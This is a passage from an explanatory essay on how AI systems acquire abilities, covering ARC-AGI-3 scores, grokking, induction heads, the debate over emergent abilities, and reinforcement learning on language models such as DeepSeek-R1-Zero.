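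SIMA 2 usually gets an instruction in words, so it doesn't have to discover what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, is therefore a closer test of infant-like learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or what counts as winning. The designers assumed only the kind of knowledge that psychologists look for in infants, such as the expectation that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

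Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that a player may pass it by luck, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier. The score depends on the number of actions a player needs, so it measures sample efficiency within the game. For each level that an agent completes, it earns

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. Squaring the ratio makes wasteful exploration very costly.

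The human figure for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means at least one person solved each game, though a typical person might not solve them all.

In a 2025 preview of a set of games, the best AI entry scored 12.58%, while most human attempts succeeded, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The entry was a small network that used RL to learn which actions changed the screen. The full set of games was harder for the best language models of the time. The highest score at its launch was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

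### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 under ARC Prize's standard setup, and 99.9% under another called the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup keeps only the notes it writes for itself between moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit in its context.

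OpenAI had noticed in July that memory was important. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved any level after the first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

The table combines launch scores with scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard scores for the three newest models that have one come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition.

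| Model | Date, 2026 | Standard setup | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

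The highest scores for Argon and both versions of Astra come from the setup with more memory, and those for Fable 5.2 and Carbon probably do too. Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best standard score. Like AdA, it learned each game from a record of its own actions, without any change to its weights.

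GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people needed. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. GPT-6 Astra took notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did.

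This efficiency was limited to play within the game, since before its first move a language model has already been trained on far more text than a child hears in years. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

### How much of this is transfer

High scores on new games may partly reflect training on very similar ones. The foundation suspects this happened with its older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a player works out a rule from a few pairs of example grids. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the foundation found that the model translated numbers into the colours those puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

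The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the 25 public ones. That rules out simple memorising, but a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same format and train on those. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for neural networks, called the model impressive but complained that outsiders know little about how it works. The scores therefore show that current models can work out unfamiliar rules in small grid games, but not how much of that skill came from training on other things.

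Human guidance can also be mistaken for transfer. After studying a few public games, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a hand-built *harness*, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The harness contained a strategy that suited only some games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more flexible agent, a competition entry in which an open language model tests ideas about a game in short bursts of actions. The model writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files, which it can consult after its context has filled up. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. The agent learns during play, but the developer supplied much of the procedure it uses to learn.

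### Where transfer stops

Premise 6 of the argument from infancy, that training improves performance only on the trained task, is too strong as a general rule. Agents trained in XLand learned new tasks that untrained networks could not, and language models now master games without being told the rules. But a language model's success on one kind of task can be a poor predictor of its success on another that seems closely related.

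GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of ARC puzzles, but only 7.8% on the interactive games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, listed in November 2026, scored 81.7% and 2.55% respectively on the same tests. The two tests use different scoring, and limited memory probably explains some of the gap. Even so, a model can be very good at inferring a rule from examples chosen for it and still be poor at discovering one by acting.

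ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way. Marcus expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

Building with blocks is closer to what a toddler does. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 51 structures to build with a simulated robot arm and lets them experiment as often as they like. One is a T made of a single cube with two more side by side on top. If the bottom cube is lined up with the upper two, their centres lie directly above its edges, and they tip off. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees keeps them up, because its corners then reach 0.71 of a cube's width from its centre, while the upper cubes' centres are only 0.5 away.

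GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash built most of the easy structures when they could use ready-made commands such as "pick and place", but none of the harder ones. RL agents that started from scratch also failed at the harder ones. Ghugare and colleagues blame poor exploration, since the models rarely learned what they needed by experimenting. Opus 4.6 was also the model that scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so its successors may do much better with blocks.

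## Sudden abilities in networks trained by small steps

The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from a succession of different models, so it doesn't show whether small updates can abruptly change what a single network can do. To find out, researchers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. The networks in these experiments learned by predicting right answers, without rewards. They still improved through thousands of small corrections, so researchers can use them to test whether such corrections lead to gradual gains.

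### Grokking

On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2, because the numbers start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. In their best-known example, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97, where the numbers start again after 97. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

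Within 1,000 updates the network got nearly all the training examples right. On the other half of the table it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 updates, and it needed almost a million to get nearly everything right. It had memorised its examples first and learned the general rule much later. The researchers called this *grokking*.

The researchers chose conditions that made the delay extreme. In this run they left out weight decay, a method that pulls all of a network's settings slightly towards zero at each update. Weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data their networks needed. Scarce data also lengthens the delay. In one task, when the networks had only 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% increased the time they needed to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, networks learned the training and unseen examples at about the same time.

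Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the delay. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of all sums modulo 113, or about 3,800 pairs of numbers. The finished network places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers, *a* and *b*, becomes adding two angles. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

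cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value. One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of *k*, and an answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on others.

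Once Nanda and colleagues understood this circuit, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. In one test, they deleted the five circles from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on its training examples. Deleting them barely affects a network that has only memorised the examples, so a larger drop in performance means the network relies more on the circles.

| Updates | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
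|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general circuit forms gradually | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Suddenly becomes almost perfect |

The general circuit was in place well before the network did well on unseen sums, presumably because the memorised material was still interfering with it. The jump in accuracy was real, but it came at the end of some 8,000 updates of steady internal change that the test score didn't show. Nanda and colleagues found that change by first studying the finished network, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

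This pattern can occur without memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that went through their training data only once and did badly on all of it at first. They gradually built useful internal features that had little visible effect, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

### Induction heads

A network that can add modulo 113 is of little use for anything else, but language models go through an abrupt change with much wider effects. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined this change in 34 transformers. It involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again, the head finds the first "A" and makes the model more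 likely to predict "B".

Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token. Ordinary models with one layer therefore never develop induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the effect with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once the heads had formed, a model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

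The heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models was 1–2% of the way through. During the same period the models suddenly became better at using context. Before then, the probability they gave the right token was less than 1.2 times as high late in a passage as near the start, on a geometric average. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.5, and it hardly changed for the rest of training. This measure has no pass mark, and the change was large enough to show as a bump in the models' overall error curves.

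The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong in small models. Removing the heads took away most of the benefit of context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this shows only that a finished model depends on the heads, not that their formation produced the ability. But Olsson and colleagues also changed the design so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then developed the ability, and deeper models developed it earlier. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads and the ability appear at about the same time, in some cases based on just 15 checkpoints.

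Induction heads work on any tokens, including random sequences the model has never seen. Olsson and colleagues suspect that looser versions, which also match passages that are similar but not identical, account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. If so, a very general skill comes mostly from one abrupt change early in training. That change is the closest parallel in this research to the small change with broad effects that Yudkowsky sees in human evolution, though by itself it made the models only somewhat better at predicting text.

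The sudden change can have a gradual cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the induction heads and found them spread evenly through training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the critical period. The heads also don't always last. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the two strongest early induction heads in one model, OLMoE, had almost entirely stopped working as induction heads by the end of training.

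### Forecasting a jump during training

One head has to record the previous token before the other can use the record, so the appearance of the first head might be an early sign of the ability to continue repeated patterns. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small transformers that learned an artificial language. They differed only in their random seeds, which determine a network's starting settings and other chance features of training. The ability appeared between updates 5,650 and 7,400.

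Howe's alarm was triggered when the previous-token head reached a fixed strength. It gave a median warning of 975 updates, about 15% of the training time up to the jump. Watching the model's overall error gave only 50 updates of warning. Howe then set the rule before testing it on new runs, and forecast a 300-update range for the jump in each. The jump fell within that range in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a different language.

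The number of updates between alarm and jump changed when Howe altered the training settings, but the ratio of the jump's update number to the alarm's was fairly stable. Across 80 runs, it was typically about 1.19. If the alarm came at update 5,000, the jump would typically come at around update 5,950.

In another test, Howe designed a language in which remembering the previous token was useful in itself, and made it impossible for ten models to learn induction. The alarm still went off in all ten. Adding a second condition, that the model had begun to show slight signs of the ability, eliminated the false alarms.

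The models were very small, and Howe already knew which mechanism to look for. The method could help address the warning that an unknown threshold may lie ahead, but only after someone has identified what comes before the threshold, which nobody has done for general intelligence.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Abilities can also jump between models of different sizes. An *emergent ability* is one that, on a given measure, is nearly absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the models that did better than guessing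 used over ten times as much computing power as the largest model that didn't.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

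| Accuracy per digit | Average digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When accuracy per digit rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of correct answers rises by 11 percentage points. The next improvement, from 0.8 to 0.95, is half as large but adds 49 points. The ability would therefore seem to appear suddenly on a graph of whole answers, even if accuracy per digit had improved steadily. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't, since one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues found that it roughly matched the published jumps.

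Small tests make new abilities look more sudden than they are. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact scoring could hide gradual progress. They argued that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. But these tests have a threshold too. On a question with two options, a model goes from wrong to right when its probability for the correct option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

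Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers, the jumps they examined disappeared.

### Which jumps survive

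Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's answer that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. This is a good reply if the question is how useful the model is, since an invoice with one wrong digit in ten is still wrong, but not if the question is how the model changes inside, where accuracy per digit is more informative.

Scores that give partial credit can also mislead. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a test in which models unscramble words. Scores based on how many tokens were wrong barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and poorly predicted whether a model would find the word.

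Some jumps still appear when performance is measured on a smooth scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval. Performance stayed flat until the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues are right about many of the published cases, but scoring doesn't explain all of them.

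### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A language model's overall error usually falls smoothly as the model grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how this could happen even if it learned every skill abruptly. They assume that its knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that need skill number *k* is proportional to

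1 / *k*^(α+1)

where α is a positive number. After the model has learned *n* skills, its remaining avoidable error is approximately proportional to *n*^(−α).

Suppose α = 0.4 and the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up. If the first skill takes 100 updates, the tenth takes about 2,500 and the hundredth about 63,000. The model may learn the hundredth skill suddenly, but that skill comes up only 1/631 as often as the first, so learning it hardly changes the overall error. When the model has learned ten times as many skills, the avoidable error has fallen to about 40% of its earlier level.

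Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed this rule. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped at its own time, while the total error fell smoothly. As in McMurray's vocabulary simulation, the shape of the overall curve depends on when the individual sudden changes happen.

Real language models fit the idea of discrete skills less neatly. In the Pythia models, which researchers use to study training, the error on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but for most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. An entirely smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

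Researchers still use and revise the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it usually underestimates how quickly error falls with training time, and suggests a "domino" version in which networks learn skills one after another. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the original version to explain why larger networks gain less when text is scarce. Training on the same text again doesn't add examples of rare skills missing from that text.

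### Jumps that depend on luck

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

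Suppose every training run scores either 0 or 100, and the chance of scoring 100 at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises by 20 points from each size to the next. A company that trains one model per size might get 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, and conclude that the third size is a threshold. Another company using the same method might find the threshold at the second size or the fourth.

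Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions and some scored close to zero. A version three times as large learned every time. The two groups also appeared on smooth measures, so scoring doesn't explain them. The addition task did have a real threshold, a minimum size below which networks never succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

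Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that luck also affects timing. They examined ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence of numbers appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All 20 runs at the two largest sizes learned it, but some small models never did. The researchers also copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. This was enough to produce most of the ability early, so those patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked.

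These findings change how developers should forecast abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two ways to predict abilities from smaller models. One measures success rates finely enough to detect progress in models that would score zero on a normal test. The other gives small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and extrapolates from there. If success depends partly on luck, developers also need to estimate the chance that a particular run will succeed, which is hard to do because they can rarely afford to train a large model many times.

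### Consequences for the claim that progress is gradual

Grokking and induction heads show that small updates can produce sudden gains in ability *within one training run*. In both cases, the network had been changing steadily before the jump, so neither supports the idea that jumps come from nowhere.

The dispute over emergent abilities is about progress *across successive systems*. Scoring and luck can both make steady improvement look sudden, so a jump on one test is weak evidence that a new model is a break from the old ones. Michaud and colleagues' model also suggests that broad ability would improve smoothly if it consists of many skills that arrive at different times. It could still jump if many skills depended on the same missing part, as several uses of context seem to depend on induction heads.

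The ten-digit calculation matters most for how gradually a system affects the world. If a job takes ten steps and an error in any of them ruins the result, raising the reliability of each step from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of jobs done correctly from 11% to 60%. An employer might go from having no use for the system to relying on it, even though the system improved steadily. The change would be less abrupt where people can check each step and correct mistakes.

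## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

AI companies usually apply RL to a language model only after pretraining it on trillions of words, including textbooks, arguments, worked solutions and computer code. The model is therefore very unlike a newborn when RL begins. Premise 2 of the argument from infancy, that RL systems begin without skill, doesn't fit these models.

The usual method is *RL with verifiable rewards*, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In a review of 2025 quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the major new stage of training.

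### Why the head start matters

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-documented early example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped a common intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

But the model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. It began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues write that this training let it produce plausible attempts, from which RL could pick out the good ones.

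Without pretraining, reinforcement learning would have had no correct answers to reinforce. Suppose a network chooses each token at random from 100,000 possibilities, and a correct answer needs ten particular tokens in order. Its chance of success is one in 10⁵⁰, so in practice it would never earn a reward and never improve. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because a game of Go always has a winner, even when both players play badly.

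### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

Training repeated four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question, each beginning with its reasoning.
2. A program checked them. It compared a mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran computer code on a set of tests. Answers also earned a reward for using the required format.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers in the group.
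4. It adjusted the model so that the tokens in above-average answers became more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model could move.

The comparison gives answer number *i* the score

(rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. The method's name is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.

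In a smaller group of eight answers rewarded only for correctness, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If only one answer is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The right answer scores (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. The rarer result always has the larger effect, so if seven answers are right, each right answer scores about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65.

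If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the question, even if one of the wrong answers was close.

A model can therefore learn only from questions that it sometimes gets right. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

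1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 81% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one right answer. That share falls to 15% when the success rate is 1%, and to 1.6% when it is 0.1%. Developers of agents for XLand handled the same problem by choosing tasks that the current agent could sometimes do.

### The gains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each based on 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. That is slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 graphics chips.

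On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It scored 86.7% when it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. On another set of problems with five difficulty levels, its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Its accuracy on easier levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

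The curve also jumped after 8,200 updates, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both accuracy and answer length rose sharply. This change to the training caused the jump, so the jump is not evidence that small updates produce sudden gains on their own.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was still weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek trained the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, in further stages to correct these problems.

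### The dispute over the "aha moment"

Partway through training, the model stopped while solving an equation with nested square roots and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that RL had led the model to develop a new way of reasoning by itself.

They also counted words that suggest a model is checking its work, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait". Together, these words gradually became five to seven times as common during training. The word "wait" increased more abruptly. It was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after 8,000.

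Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite three studies suggesting that this kind of reflection comes from the base model, the model before RL. They also sampled answers from a base model and found long chains of reasoning in which it reconsidered its work.

DeepSeek's account of its training data supports the critics. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model was trained on many examples of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The model probably learned from text how to stop and reconsider, and RL made this common because it led to more right answers. The sudden increase in its use of "wait" may also be partly due to the new length limit, which took effect at about the same time and gave the model more room to reconsider.

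### What a base model can do with many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested this suspicion more broadly. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should beat its base model even when both get many attempts. They measured this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar on programming problems and problems with pictures.

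For example, suppose the base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises its success rate on A to 60% but makes it stop using the approach that occasionally solved B.

| Attempts | Base model, A | Base model, B | RL model, A | RL model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 16 | 56% | 28% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 0% |

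The RL model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But after 128 attempts, the base model will probably have solved both problems, and the RL model only one. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the training problems. As training progressed, success at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rare correct answers. They could judge six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of them.

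They conclude that the RL methods of the time made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce. *Distillation*, which trains a model on answers from a stronger model, did enable solutions that the base model could not produce.

AlphaGo Zero could go far beyond its starting point because its search supplied better moves to learn from. GRPO has no such search and can only reinforce answers that the model itself has produced.

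But pass@k can make RL look less important than it is. Someone has to recognise the one right answer among 128 attempts, which is often impossible without a program that can check them. Reliability also matters more in longer tasks, where an error in any step can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right far more often can finish tasks that its base model practically never would, even if the base model could already do each step some of the time.

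### Longer training and new strategies

Other researchers have looked for problems that a base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes an earlier project in which prolonged RL helped with letter-shaped puzzles that the base model had failed to solve. The paper's own experiment used artificial programming tasks that required new strategies. After RL in stages, a model reached a 100% pass rate on one family of these tasks.

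The clearest evidence comes from Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a small language of rewriting rules so that they would know exactly what the model had seen in pretraining and could check its every step. One rule lets "ae" become "c", and another lets "bc" become "a". A model that knows both can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The model saw only single steps in pretraining, and RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter.

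The researchers also limited each answer to 256 tokens. On harder problems, the ordinary steps didn't fit within this limit, so the model needed shortcuts such as going straight from "bae" to "a". At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

Better luck can't explain this, because zero successes in 1,024 attempts suggests a success rate below about 0.3%. By the formula, a rate that low would give less than a 5% chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts.

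At first, RL only made the model better at single steps. Shortcuts that combined several steps in sequence began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at around 12,500. Someone running a short experiment would have missed them and concluded that RL added nothing new.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but levelled off because it copied any invalid steps in those answers. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes a step less likely if that step is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

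RL still depended on pretraining, and never reliably found the shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely put one simplifying step directly after another. This resembles the argument that infants learn quickly because of the expectations they start with, in that practice can teach a learner a great deal only if it starts with something suitable to build on.

The result also held in a real language model, the four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which the researchers taught to simplify logical circuits. After RL, the model solved between 4 and 27 of the 40 problems at each level that needed shortcuts, with 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of these problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Training had never demonstrated or required one particular shortcut, but the model applied it correctly on seven of the nine circuits that needed it.

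These problems were hard mainly because of the limit on length. With more steps, a base model might have solved some of them using longer procedures. RL produced shorter procedures that the base model didn't use, which is a gain, but a smaller one than solving problems that the base model couldn't have solved with any number of steps.

### Evidence that short training mostly changes presentation

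Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 13 points during RL. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. RL mainly strengthened features related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas.

The researchers then added these features to the base model without RL. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% achieved with RL. The share correct in any format changed much less. Most of the apparent gain in mathematics had come from presenting answers so that the checking program could find them.

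When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 40.8%. The longer training therefore modestly improved its mathematics.

A separate test used 29 school-level problems that a related model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion but is a weak test of it, because the base model solved these problems on almost a quarter of its attempts.

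*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines RL with guidance from a teacher. The researchers find problems at the edge of a model's ability, have the teacher guide the model on those, and then use RL to consolidate what it has learned. This raised success rates with both one attempt and 256 attempts in models from three families. Since distillation alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve, much of the improvement may come from the teacher.

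The disagreement is therefore partly about how long RL runs and what the model starts with. Short runs mostly make existing skills more reliable, while long runs can combine those skills into procedures that the base model almost never produces. Most of these experiments used small models, and none shows how far the largest training runs at leading companies extend what their base models can do.

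### Faster progress since 2024

RL can also affect how quickly AI systems improve from one to the next. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared reasoning models with other models on four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026).

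| Measure | What it is based on | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many different tests | Yes |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of tasks that models can complete | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Code written in at most five attempts, without outside tools | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The others included a line with one bend, an exponential curve, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. To avoid favoring curves that merely matched past data, Epoch AI fitted each one to the earlier data and tested how well it predicted the next six months.

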